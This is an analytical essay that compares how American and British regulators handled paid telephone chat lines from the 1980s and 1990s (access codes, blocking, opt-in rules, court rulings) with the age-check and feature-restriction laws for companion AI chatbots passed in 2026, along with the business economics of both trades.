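# Regulating paid telephone chat lines, and its lessons for companion AI

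## How paid chat lines and companion AI make their money

A premium-rate service is a telephone service charged to the customer's phone bill, with the money shared between the phone company and the business that supplies the service. From the early 1980s, companies in the United States and Britain used this arrangement to sell conversation, some sexual and some merely friendly, by the call or by the minute. A chat line is a premium-rate service that sells talk, either between callers or with a paid operator. Americans called paid sexual messages, recorded or live, "dial-a-porn". American law came to call premium-rate services "pay-per-call" services, and most of them had numbers beginning with 900. Children ran up bills that their parents could not pay, and anyone who could dial could reach sexual recordings. Regulators responded with age checks, price announcements, spending caps, refund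 rights and pressure on the phone companies.

Companion AI sells something similar. The term covers chatbots that companies design or sell to act as a friend, partner or sexual partner over many conversations. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes them from general assistants by their continuity. A companion keeps a fixed character and remembers earlier conversations, whereas an assistant answers a question and the session ends. Paid chat lines and companion AI draw many of the same complaints. Whether a telephone rule would work on a chatbot depends first on who gets the money, when, and for what.

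### From the call to the bill

Every paid call involved a caller, a phone company, a provider (the business that supplied the conversation or message) and a line subscriber (the person who held the phone account and received the bill). The caller and the line subscriber were often different people.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision 89-03-061* (1989) shows how money reached the providers of 900-number programmes. It approved terms for Pacific Bell, the state's largest local phone company. A provider paid Pacific Bell $2,000 to set up a programme and $200 for each line. The provider chose its own price, up to $5 for the first minute, $1 for each further minute and $20 for the whole call, so a ten-minute call at the top rate cost $14. Pacific Bell carried each call, timed it in 30-second units and put the provider's price on the line subscriber's bill in place of the usual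 call charge. It collected the money, deducted a fee for billing each call, a fee for connection time and a small surcharge, and sent the provider the rest once a month. The Commission left billing for sexual programmes to private contracts, which allowed phone companies to refuse to bill for them.

The split between phone companies and providers varied widely, which affected how much a provider gained from a long call. Christianity Today's *AT&T Acts to End Phone-Sex Services* (1988) reported that in early 1988 AT&T, the largest American long-distance company, charged callers 50 cents for a 900 call and passed on 2 to 5 cents. On those terms, a provider needed an enormous number of calls. By 1990, AT&T usually kept 10% of what callers paid as a billing fee, plus its charges for delivering the calls, according to a document from the FEC, the American regulator of campaign finance. A provider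 that set its own price per minute and kept most of the proceeds benefited directly from longer calls.

New York Telephone took half of the charge whether or not anyone paid the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dial-It Telephone Services Reach Out and Touch Your Wallet* (1989). Providers therefore bore the risk of unpaid bills, and one West Coast firm put its losses from uncollected calls at $400,000 a year.

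Britain's Talkabout had no such split, because British Telecom (BT), the recently privatised national phone company, ran the service itself. BT launched it in Bristol in 1983 and charged between 11p and 41p for three minutes, depending on the time of day. In Hansard (1988), the record of British parliamentary debates, the Conservative MP Geoffrey Dickens described quarterly bills above £1,000 in homes where £40 was normal. Even at the highest rate, £1,000 paid for about 122 hours of talk, and a caller could use all of them before the line subscriber saw a bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Regulators Answer Protests of Huge 976 Phone Charges* (1987) describes a California father, Clester Jones, who learned of a $5,312 debt to a sexual line only when his phone went dead, because his 15-year-old son had hidden the bill. Jones took two extra jobs to pay it.

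### Types of paid line

Recorded messages were the cheapest product to supply because the provider paid for the recording once and each further call cost it very little. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision 87-12-017* (1987), a message on the state's 976 numbers, a local forerunner of its 900 service, could last no more than 180 seconds, and the provider's machine had to hang up after playing it once. Judge Oakes noted in a 1984 ruling on Carlin Communications, a dial-a-porn provider, that one number could take up to 50,000 calls an hour. The First Amendment Encyclopedia puts traffic to New York City's sexual lines at 6 million calls or more during six months of 1985.

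A live one-to-one line connects the caller with an operator, so the provider pays for a person's time on every call. In 1989, a Los Angeles Times reporter tried one that was advertised on television. A recording announced a $5 charge and gave the reporter a personal code and a second number, which led to Linda, a 22-year-old graduate. She said the work paid badly, and then someone else cut off the call. The companies behind the line employed about 500 people. Another of their numbers cost $19.95 a call, and the reporter was billed $79.80 for it, although three of the calls went unanswered.

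Group chat lines, which Americans called "gab" or party lines, needed far fewer staff because the callers entertained one another. The provider supplied the equipment to connect the calls and people to monitor them. Talkabout connected up to ten people at a time, and from 1986 BT promised one monitor for every two conversations on its teenage service, or roughly one for every twenty callers. In California, monthly billings for gab lines rose from $992,000 in the autumn of 1986 to $2.7 million the following May.

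Callers to a virtual chat line record messages for each other and listen to the replies, so they do not need to be on the line at the same time. They pay for the time they spend recording and listening. In 1989, Betsy Superfon, who ran the business behind Linda's line, was already planning a voice-message service, which the Los Angeles Times likened to a postal system.

These distinctions mattered legally. Carlin had used its 976 numbers to connect callers with each other, and in December 1987 the California Public Utilities Commission ruled that the terms for those numbers covered recordings only. The commission's later scheme for 900 numbers assigned the prefix 303 to sexual material, 505 to live conversation and 844 to other recordings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New System to Block Telephone Dial-a-Porn Calls Gets Approval*. Households could therefore block one kind of service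 and keep the rest.

### The size of the telephone trade

The most detailed early figures come from California, where Pacific Bell had to open its books to the regulator. In 1987 callers there made 4.5 million calls a month to more than 875 lines, and the Los Angeles Times expected billings for the year to pass $85 million. Sexual lines brought in more than 60% of the revenue and teenage party lines another 15%. The public-information lines that Pacific Bell had most wanted, on subjects such as AIDS and immigration, drew under 5% of calls, although promoters had presented the trade as the start of the information age.

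National totals are rougher. Some in the business put the total above $400 million a year in 1989. Two years later the Los Angeles Times' *Selective Blocking of 'Dial-a-Porn' Approved* put it at nearly $500 million and gave $2 a minute as a common price. In October 1992 the U.S. Congress described a billion-dollar industry in the findings that open its *Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act* (1992). Congress gave no method, so the apparent doubling within about a year may owe as much to different ways of counting as to growth. All of these totals also include horoscopes, sports scores and weather.

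The figures for Britain cover providers and lines rather than revenue. In May 1989 a minister told Parliament that the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, then the competition authority, had found some 120 providers operating about 11,000 lines. He had no figures for individual phone networks because the law did not require providers to register their services (Hansard, 1989).

### How companion AI charges

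Companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). At that pace, they would take in $600 million a year. The American paid phone line business of 1991 would be worth over $1 billion in today's money, but only part of it was conversation, so the two businesses are probably of the same order of magnitude.

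Maoxiang, a companion app from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses most of the current ways of charging. It sells a subscription at 25 yuan a month (a little under $4), a virtual currency called "cat food" at 100 units for one yuan, and extra chapters of its stories. Huxiu's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, compares the design to that of video games and online novels, where customers make many small payments as their attachment grows. Maoxiang earned more than $22 million through Apple's store between its launch in March 2024 and October 2026, not counting Android sales or advertising. It had only one to two million users in most months, while ByteDance's general assistant, Doubao, has more than 200 million a day. Yet in the first quarter of 2026 Maoxiang had the highest revenue of any generative AI app on iPhones in China.

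Character.AI, an American platform on which users talk to invented or famous characters, shows that companion AI can cost more to run than it earns. It had about 12 million users when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). From January to August it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue was a little over $5.3 million. Subscriptions had never brought in more than $2.8 million in a month, according to Huxiu. The company also faced lawsuits from families of teenagers who had died or harmed themselves, but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the court filing, the business would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits. The service is still running while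 the company looks for a buyer. It will close if none appears, the company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

Other companies have tied payment more openly to romance and sex. Replika, an app that gives each user a single AI friend, has reserved romantic relationships for paying customers and sold virtual clothes and gifts for the character. It removed erotic role-play in February 2023 but, after protests, restored it the next month for users who had joined earlier. In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, added a flirtatious animated companion named Ani to its Grok chatbot, first for subscribers paying $30 a month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to age-verified adults, but the company later postponed the launch. China's rules on human-like AI services forbid companies from offering virtual intimate relationships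 to minors or inducing addiction.

An app store or card processor usually handles payments between the user and the company, roughly as the phone company used to. For years Apple and Google took a standard 30% of digital purchases, and 15% from smaller developers, though courts and regulators have since forced changes in several markets. A company that sells through its own website pays a card processor about 3% instead. In Britain, Ofcom, the communications regulator, took charge of premium-rate services in February 2025. This category, which covers paid chat lines, also includes app-store purchases that customers put on their phone bills, according to Ofcom's *Annual Market Review for Phone-Paid Services 2024–2025* (2025).

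### Where the two trades differ

The most visible difference is that telephone chat lines charged by the minute, while companion apps such as Maoxiang sell flat-rate subscriptions. Maoxiang's users spend an average of 14.8 minutes a day in the app. At the $2 a minute common on American lines in 1991, that would have cost almost $900 a month, whereas Maoxiang's monthly plan costs less than $4. A flat price does not cap spending when a company also sells credits. One Maoxiang user spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months, about thirteen times the price of the subscription over that period. Telephone callers also ran up debts that surfaced weeks later, whereas app users generally pay at the time of purchase.

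Chat lines and companion AI also differ in what it costs to supply another hour of talk. A live operator could serve only one caller at a time. Recordings and group lines were cheap to extend, but a recording could not respond and a group line depended on who else had called. Companion AI responds to each user individually, as an operator did, at a cost closer to that of a recording. Character.AI's computing bill came to less than 60 cents per user per month. A chat line earned more from each extra minute, but a companion company that charges a flat fee pays for the extra minute and earns nothing from it directly. It gains later if the user renews, buys credits or sees advertisements.

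Most of the scandals over bills arose because households shared a telephone. A son could make the calls and his father would owe the money, and the provider often knew neither of them. A companion app normally has an account for each user, so the company can record an age, set a spending limit or show a warning for one person, while a phone company could do so only for a whole household. The user may still not be the person paying, since a teenager may be using a parent's card or telephone.

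Finally, chat lines kept almost no record of their callers, though an operator might recognise a regular. From 1992 American law required the phone bill to show the type of service and the amount, date, time and duration of each call, but not what was said. A companion's stored history is part of what the customer pays for. It also gives the company a record of the user's loneliness, sexual interests and spending, which it could use to spot someone in trouble or to sell more effectively. That record can outlast the company. In the Character.AI bankruptcy, 40 state attorneys general have asked the court to impose privacy and safety conditions, PYMNTS reported.

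## Keeping minors off sex lines: access codes, credit cards and blocking

Dial-a-porn providers in the early 1980s played a recorded message to whoever dialled, so they could not tell a child from an adult. In December 1983 Congress nevertheless made it a crime to sell "obscene or indecent" messages by telephone to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $50,000 or six months in prison. Under American case law, the Constitution does not protect obscene speech, but adults have a right to hear indecent speech, which is sexually offensive without being obscene. Congress therefore gave providers a safe harbour, a set of steps that would protect them from prosecution, and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to define those steps within 180 days.

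The FCC needed three attempts because Carlin Communications, the New York provider, challenged each set of rules in the federal appeals court for New York. Lawyers call the rulings Carlin I, II and III. In all three, the court accepted that protecting children was a strong enough reason to restrict speech, but it required the government to prove that nothing less restrictive for adults would work.

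### Night-only hours and credit cards

In June 1984 the FCC gave providers two ways to qualify for the safe harbour. They could operate only between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. Eastern Time, or they could take payment by credit card before the message began. The card option suited live services, whose operators already asked for a card number. Recorded lines charged callers through the phone bill after the call, so they could qualify only by limiting their hours.

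The Second Circuit's *Carlin Communications Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1984), or Carlin I, set aside the night-only rule because it blocked adults without reliably keeping children out. Adults could not call during school hours, when most children were in class. After nine, a child needed only about ninety seconds alone with a telephone, and nine o'clock in New York was six o'clock in California. Carlin could also have run a daytime recording that told callers when to ring back.

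The Second Circuit also doubted that the FCC had looked hard enough for better alternatives. The FCC had rejected access codes because Carlin said they would ruin its business, yet it had dismissed the same complaint from Carlin about the night hours. Phone companies had told the FCC that no equipment on the market could block selected numbers from a customer's premises, but some federal offices in Washington had already blocked all 976 calls after their staff ran up large dial-a-porn bills. The court also wondered whether access codes would need an age check at all, since parents would probably intercept a code mailed to a child.

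### Access codes and New York's one-way network

In October 1985 the FCC replaced the night-hours option with access codes and kept the credit card option. An adult who wanted to hear the messages would write to the provider, giving a date of birth and a credit card or driver's licence number. Once the provider had reasonably established that the applicant was 18, it would post a code, which the caller would key in before each message. Providers would pay for the system and cancel any code that a customer had lost or a minor had used.

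This could not work in New York. New York Telephone's announcement network carried sound in one direction only. A call went to one of fifteen local centres, which played the recording, and nothing the caller keyed in could reach the provider. The FCC suggested that providers could move to ordinary two-way lines, but they earned nothing from calls on those lines. In *Carlin Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986), or Carlin II, the Second Circuit found that the rule would put Carlin out of business in New York. It set the rule aside for that network without deciding whether it was valid elsewhere.

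The judges preferred a blocking device in the caller's home. New York Telephone was building a circuit, to sell for under $50, that could recognise up to 128 combinations of digits and drop the call before it connected. Pacific Bell had announced one for no more than $5. The FCC had rejected these devices because parents would have to buy them and a child could always use another telephone. The Second Circuit asked why the sellers should not pay. The phone company kept 9.4 of the 11.4 cents that an average call brought in, and the provider got 2. This gave the phone company more than half a million dollars a month from dial-a-porn. As for other telephones, a New York Telephone study had traced only 144 of 8,358 calls to pay phones. Blocking at home would also let adults call sex lines without putting their names on a list of callers.

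### Scrambling, and why home blocking lost

The FCC's third set of rules, in 1987, kept credit cards and access codes and added scrambling, in which the provider garbled the sound and the caller needed a descrambler to understand it. The FCC had rejected this idea two years earlier because it believed each customer would have to install equipment at home. AT&T then described a battery-powered descrambler, costing about $15, that a caller could hold against the earpiece of any telephone. Scrambling equipment cost the provider between $150 and $2,500. Having a descrambler did not show that a caller was an adult, so the scheme depended on shops refusing to sell them to minors, which the FCC could only urge the states to require, and on parents keeping their own descramblers out of reach.

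By this time, a newer two-way system had made access codes possible in New York. A provider would pay $36,000 to $73,000 to connect to it, then $6,000 to $12,000 a month. The FCC said providers had offered no figures to show that this was too much, but the court's earlier figures suggest it was a heavy charge. In the six months to April 1985, New York's sexual lines took 6 to 7 million calls a month, so the First Amendment Encyclopedia's total of 6 million for the whole period is too low. At 2 cents a call, providers shared about $130,000 a month across eight channels, or some $16,000 each. The monthly fee alone would have taken between a third and three-quarters of a channel's income.

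Home blocking devices looked less practical when reviewed a second time. Children could unplug or reprogram them, and devices installed out of children's reach were hard for parents to update when numbers changed. In a survey by Ameritech, the Midwestern phone group, more than 70% of households with children were interested in blocking dial-a-porn when the interviewer mentioned no price, but only 3% to 5% said they would definitely pay 75 cents a month for it. The FCC estimated that supplying devices to even 5% of the country's 30 million families with children would cost $37.5 million. If providers paid a third of that, each of the hundred or so in business would owe $125,000.

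The Second Circuit's *Carlin Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1988), or Carlin III, accepted this reasoning and upheld the rules. It compared them to laws that make bookshops keep sexual magazines in sealed wrappers or behind a screen, where adults can still buy them. A law student, John Olivo, had proposed that each sexual message open with a burst of tones, and that a cheap device in the home cut the line when it detected them. Nobody had built such a device, but the court ordered the FCC to reopen the question if this or any other less restrictive technology became available.

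Calls to New York's sexual lines fell from over 14 million a month in 1983 to under 5 million in 1986, although no FCC rule had stayed in force for long. The novelty had presumably worn off. A fall in calls after a later rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule caused it.

### A total ban and the Supreme Court

Three months after Carlin III, Congress gave up on screening and banned indecent commercial messages even to adults. Sable Communications, a Carlin affiliate in Los Angeles, sued. In *Sable Communications of California v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld the ban on obscene messages and unanimously struck down the ban on indecent ones. The government had argued that only a total ban would keep children out. The Court replied that nobody had tried the 1987 rules for long enough to know whether that was true. In the most direct testimony on the question, a federal prosecutor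 had told Congress that access codes and screening would almost eliminate calls from minors. The Court wrote that, for all the evidence showed, only "a few of the most enterprising and disobedient young people" would get through.

The justices also said telephone lines deserved more freedom than radio, where they had allowed limits on indecent broadcasts. People who call a sex line have chosen to dial it and are willing to pay, while radio listeners may come across an indecent programme by surprise.

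Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but pointed out that it rested on a value judgment. The same evidence, he wrote, could support a ban if one thought that even a few determined children were too many. Data about telephones could not settle how few was few enough, and that question divided the judges who later had to choose between opt-out and opt-in.

### The Helms Amendment

Congress tried again in November 1989, with an amendment named after Senator Jesse Helms. A phone company that billed for an indecent service and passed money to the provider could no longer connect a line to that service unless the subscriber had requested access in writing. Courts called this opt-in system reverse blocking or presubscription.

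Under the FCC's June 1990 rules, a provider had to tell the phone company in writing that its service was indecent and require a credit card, an access code or a descrambler. A provider that did its own billing avoided the opt-in requirement but still had to use one of those three checks. The FCC said the rules covered live conversation as well as recordings, although government lawyers had told a New York court that live lines were exempt.

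Congress produced almost no evidence for its choice. No committee examined the amendment, and the Senate had only minutes to consider it. The evidence came out in two lawsuits. In August 1990, Judge Robert Patterson of the Southern District of New York suspended the law as it applied to indecent messages in *American Information Enterprises, Inc. v. Thornburgh* (1990). The Second Circuit reversed that decision in *Dial Information Services Corporation of New York v. Thornburgh* (1991). The Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to both the law and the FCC's rules in *Information Providers' Coalition for Defense of the First Amendment v. FCC* (1991). The Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit's ruling in 1992, according to a Justice Department brief.

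Providers also argued that "indecent" was too vague a word for a criminal law and that the law would turn phone companies into censors. Both appeals courts disagreed, holding that the FCC had defined the word and that the law left providers to label their own services.

### Opt-out against opt-in

Under opt-out blocking, every telephone can reach a service unless the line subscriber asks the phone company to block it. Since Carlin III, phone companies had become able to block calls at their own exchanges, where a child could not disable the block. New York Telephone gave adult services the prefix 970 and would block the whole prefix free of charge for any household that called to ask. It permanently blocked the prefix from pay phones and from telephones outside the state. It also imposed a block itself after two billing complaints from the same line.

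With opt-out blocking, a parent usually asks for a block after seeing the calls on a bill, by which time the child has heard at least one message. Whether that matters depends on whether one message can do harm. Park Dietz, a forensic psychiatrist who had served on the Attorney General's pornography commission in 1986, testified that a single exposure could harm a child at once. Judge Patterson thought Dietz's three cases were too few for a valid study, and added that they proved the government's interest in protecting children but did not show that many children were getting through. The Second Circuit thought the testimony important and compared opt-out blocking to locking the barn after the horse had gone, an image the Ninth Circuit also used. If Dietz was wrong and the harm comes from calling repeatedly, a monthly bill followed by a block would prevent much of it.

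Blocking had been available in New York for more than two years when the Second Circuit decided the appeal, and subscribers had blocked only 4% (about 184,000) of the 4.6 million residential lines that could reach the 970 prefix. Patterson noted that parents had every chance to act, since their bills listed the calls, and that the court had heard no substantial evidence of complaints about children. On that reading, most households had no problem to solve. The Second Circuit took the same number as proof that blocking "simply does not do the job", citing an "Awareness Study" in which half of New York households did not know that the lines existed or that they could block them.

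There were about 80 million American households in 1980, and the FCC counted 30 million families with children, or roughly three in eight households. If New York was similar and every blocked line belonged to a family with children, about one in nine of these families had blocked their line. If only half of them knew enough to act, about one in five of the informed families had blocked. Poor publicity therefore explains part of the low blocking rate, and Patterson conceded that New York Telephone could have promoted the service better. But poor publicity does not explain why at least four in five informed families left their lines open.

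Some of those parents will have trusted their children or seen no harm in the calls, and others may never have got round to blocking them. Most households in Ameritech's survey were interested in blocking when no price was mentioned, yet by this estimate at most about one New York family in nine had taken it up, although it was free. The other 96% of lines stayed open to any child in the house. The appeals court was right that opt-out left nearly every telephone unprotected, though Patterson was also right that an open line does not mean a child used it.

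Neither side had much evidence of actual calls by children. Dietz recalled reading in a newspaper that Pacific Bell had received a hundred complaints in a month. The former head of the Californian providers' association put the figure at a hundred a year before blocking began, and said that blocking had greatly reduced it. A provider who took hundreds of thousands of New York calls a month had heard of two complaints. New York's utility regulator had concluded five times since 1988 that voluntary blocking was enough. Most of these witnesses had money at stake, and parents could complain only about calls they noticed. In 1985 New York Telephone did not list local 976 calls on its bills, because doing so would have cost almost $48 million a year. At an average of 11 cents a call, a child could have listened to a hundred messages for about $11, which few parents would have queried.

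The FCC objected that children could still get around blocking from pay phones, through other area codes or at a friend's house. New York had dealt with pay phones, and Patterson thought phone companies could extend its approach to other area codes. The evidence before the Ninth Circuit was less encouraging. Providers admitted that California's blocking did not stop calls to adult lines in other states. Ameritech and Southwestern Bell reported the same gap in their own regions, and BellSouth and Pacific Bell doubted that all adult services would ever use one prefix.

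Patterson replied that a child could also reach sex lines from a friend's house under opt-in. That is true, but the risk is much smaller. Under opt-out, a New York child could expect the lines to be open in 96 out of 100 friends' homes, while under opt-in they would be open only if the friend's parents had written to ask for sexual messages.

The government's own survey suggests that requiring adults to ask for access would burden them more than the Ninth Circuit thought. The court considered it no more of a burden than subscribing to a magazine or asking a shop assistant for one kept under the counter. Among surveyed households that had recently used the lines, more than 70% said they were not "very likely" to sign up in writing, and more than 60% were not even "somewhat likely". New York Telephone forecast a loss of more than 7 million calls a year. When Pennsylvania introduced an opt-in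 requirement in 1989, providers closed or changed what they offered, although Patterson noted that they had done almost nothing to persuade customers to sign up. Providers said that their customers called on impulse. Patterson gave this little weight, and added that opt-in would also discourage practical jokers and the curious, whose calls are a smaller loss.

The two New York courts disagreed about the order in which to weigh these points. Patterson compared the burdens that each method put on speakers and listeners, and left out the burden on parents because the law traditionally expects them to supervise their own children. That approach clearly favors opt-out. The Second Circuit first asked whether a method achieved the goal. It found that opt-out did not, so the lighter burden of opt-out no longer mattered, and it added that parents deserve laws that help them. The Ninth Circuit asked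 only whether the FCC had enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept its finding that opt-out was ineffective. That standard is easier to meet than proof, so the court decided less than its result suggests.

### How many callers were children

The Religious Alliance, a campaign group, told the FCC that children, most of them aged 10 to 16, made over 70% of all dial-a-porn calls. The Ninth Circuit repeated the figure in its summary of the public comments without testing it. Phone company records showed which line a call came from but not who was speaking, so a reliable percentage would have required a survey of callers, including children who had reason to lie.

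The evidence the courts discussed includes no such survey. New York Telephone's pay phone study recorded where calls came from but not callers' ages. The government's survey covered households that used the lines, and its own expert thought that 40% to 50% of use went unreported. In 1989 the Supreme Court noted that no member of Congress had offered a considered estimate of how often minors got through. If the 70% figure had held in New York in 1986, when callers made just under 5 million adult calls a month, children would have made up to 3.5 million of them. That many calls should have left more evidence in the complaints of 1990, when bills listed the calls, than Patterson found, but complaints are too poor a measure to rule the figure out. Some children certainly called, as the $5,312 bill in California showed. Their share of calls is unknown, and an estimate from a group campaigning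 for the restriction is not enough to establish it.

### Britain's PIN

From 25 July 1994, BT customers had to apply for a PIN before they could call adult lines. Fagan (1994) reported the results about three weeks later in *Chattabox accuses BT*, relying mostly on the chat-line company Chattabox's account. Chattabox had cut its staff from 70 to four. Its director, Sue Horwood, said that the industry had shrunk from more than 30 companies at its peak to about five, with some 3,000 jobs lost, and that BT would lose £15 million a year. She also said that 20,000 people had requested application forms but BT had issued only 5,500 PINs. BT said that it did not recognise any of those figures and that it had issued 6,000 PINs, enough to match demand.

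The two sides roughly agreed on the number of PINs but disagreed about what it meant. If Horwood was right about the forms, nearly three-quarters of the people who requested one had no PIN at that point. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the form, and others may still have been waiting. The claims about the industry need more caution because Horwood gave no date for the peak, so some of the companies may have closed before July. Thirty companies of Chattabox's former size would have employed about 2,100 people, so a loss of 3,000 jobs is plausible only if the others were larger.

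Even BT's own figure of 6,000 PINs equalled only about three for every 10,000 of its roughly 20 million residential lines. In New York, where access to paid lines was open by default, 4% of subscribers blocked it. In Britain, where access was blocked by default, a far smaller share opened it, at least in the first weeks. Because nearly everyone kept the default, a regulator who chooses it settles most of the outcome, and cannot treat the households that do nothing as having agreed to it.

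BT published no count of young callers before or after the British scheme, so whether it protected children has to be inferred. The inference that it did is fairly strong for calls made from home, because almost no household had a PIN, and a child in a household without one could not reach the lines that required it. Children could still discover a parent's code or call services outside the scheme, such as the foreign numbers to which some providers later moved.

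The damage to the trade is better documented, though the witness had an interest in it. Adults could still call if they filled in a form, but many who had enjoyed the lines evidently did not want to tell BT about it, a reluctance the Second Circuit had worried about in 1986. A company might have survived on a few thousand committed customers, but not if it depended on impulse calls from the general public. Opt-in closed the lines to children by closing them to almost everybody, and the British figures cannot show how many of the lost callers were under 18.

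American law let adults avoid the opt-in system by calling providers that took credit cards. These providers had little to fear from the Helms Amendment and perhaps something to gain, because it burdened rivals that charged callers through their phone bills. Yet the government showed that card-billing companies had paid for much of the New York lawsuit against the amendment. Callers without a credit card could not avoid the opt-in system this way, and neither court estimated how many there were.

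## Age checks for companion AI, compared with the telephone rules

Legislators writing rules for companion AI face the choice that divided the New York judges in 1990 and 1991. Some laws resemble opt-in access, because the provider must keep certain features off until it has established that the user is an adult. Others resemble opt-out blocking, because everyone gets the full product until something triggers a restriction. For telephone services, the trigger was usually a parent's request for a block. Under most chatbot laws, it is the company's knowledge that a user is a minor, which the company may never gain if it doesn't ask users their age.

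American states have moved fastest. Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws of California, Hawaii and New York are in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. California and New York have since added second, stricter laws, which are the closest modern counterparts to opt-in access.

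### Features off until the user shows adulthood

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of feature as "unsafe". One is sexually explicit output. Most of the others concern friendship: a chatbot that suggests it is human or has feelings, implies a personal relationship with the user, flatters, offers opinions as its own, or asks unprompted about the user's emotions. The law also bars chatbots from using personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

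A provider may offer these features to someone in New York only after an approved method has shown that the person is not a minor. Elsewhere the statute defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the provider actually knows to be under 18, which looks like the looser rule of other states. The Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier version in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that these standards conflict and that the bill in effect requires age checks for all users. The law firm Fox Rothschild also reads it as shifting the burden to the provider, which must check first. In practice, adults who decline the check get the same version of the chatbot as minors.

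The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for customer service, narrow research or technical tools, and internal business use. General assistants therefore seem to be covered, and AFP's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026) names ChatGPT as an example, though no court has yet ruled on this. New York Telephone could put sexual lines behind one prefix without affecting other calls, but a general chatbot may help with homework and act as a girlfriend in the same conversation. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, fears that the law will cut teenagers off from tutoring and coding help. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum makes the narrower criticism that the law's categories don't make clear where ordinary responsiveness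 ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

The chatbot law takes its standards for age checks from rules that New York's attorney general issued in July 2026 for addictive social media feeds. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains that these rules let companies estimate a user's age from a face, a voice or behaviour, infer it from other facts, such as the history of an email address, or verify it with official identification or records. The rules start on 25 January 2027, 24 days after the chatbot law, which supplies its own rules until then. A provider may accept a user's claim to be a minor but not a claim to be an adult. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the provider, and it must delete the information immediately after the check.

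California's Adam's Law (SB 1119), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, requires providers either to determine each user's age or to apply its child protections to everyone, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Those protections largely switch off memory of earlier conversations and limit use to an hour at a time and two hours a day. The provider may not relax them until it actually knows that the user is an adult. A general assistant could perhaps operate under these limits, but a companion app could not easily do so, because most of what it sells is a fixed character with a memory. For companion apps, the choice therefore amounts to an age check.

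*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes how the check will work. Another California law requires phone and computer operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and opens an app, the system sends the developer an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A chatbot in a web browser may get no such signal, so its provider must meet the standard of California's social media law. The draft rules under that law accept facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic proofs of age. They reject a user's own declaration, even though the signal sent to apps relies on an age that somebody typed during setup.

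Congress has considered a similar rule but has not enacted it. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for the GUARD Act, which would require companion chatbots to verify every user's age and refuse minors (Roll Call, 2026). An amendment limited the checks to companions and left out general models (Roll Call, 2026). In June the House passed its own online safety package, 267 to 117, without the duty of care that senators wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In mid-November senators still hoped to attach child safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

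Australia and Britain also put the check first, but mainly for sexual or otherwise harmful material. Industry codes that Australia's eSafety Commissioner registered in 2025 have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. Where a chatbot can produce sexual or self-harm material, the provider must use age assurance to keep it from under-18s. In Britain, the Online Safety Act has required services with pornography to use "highly effective" age assurance since July 2025. Ofcom accepts facial estimation, photo identification, credit card checks and records from banks or mobile networks, among other methods, but not a tick-box. It explained in 2024 that the Act covered chatbots that share users' creations, search several websites or generate pornography, none of which a private companion offering only friendship did. The government promised in February 2026 to extend the Act's rules on illegal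 content to every chatbot, but that step alone would not require age checks for companions that offer only friendship.

### Features on until the provider learns the user is a minor

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. Unlike the telephone rules, its protections for minors apply only when the provider knows that a user is a minor, so a provider that has not asked about age does not owe them to a 14-year-old. Once the provider knows, it must tell the minor that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit content.

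Adam's Law repeals those duties on 1 January 2027, but its own protections for children do not start until 1 July. This seems to leave a six-month gap in which California providers must sort users by age but have few duties specific to minors. The general requirements on suicide and on disclosing that a chatbot is not human still apply to all users.

In most of the other states, as Tobey and colleagues explain, the duties begin once the provider knows that it is dealing with a minor or has good grounds to think so, which is a broader standard than actual knowledge. A user who mentions a tenth-grade teacher or a sixteenth birthday has given the provider such grounds, and a companion that stores conversations holds plenty of these remarks. A dial-a-porn provider's recording could not pick them up. The companion company is more like a live operator, who might hear that a caller was a boy. But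 the rule still depends on someone reviewing the stored conversations, or on a court deciding later that the company should have reviewed them.

Colorado and Georgia have closed part of this loophole by requiring providers to estimate ages with commercially reasonable methods. Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that the user will reach sexually explicit features. Connecticut's law, which Tobey and colleagues single out for its different approach, bars providers from offering minors a companion that could foreseeably engage in listed harmful interactions, so a provider can comply by changing the product instead of checking customers' ages. New York's earlier companion law and Rhode Island's law add no special duties for minors.

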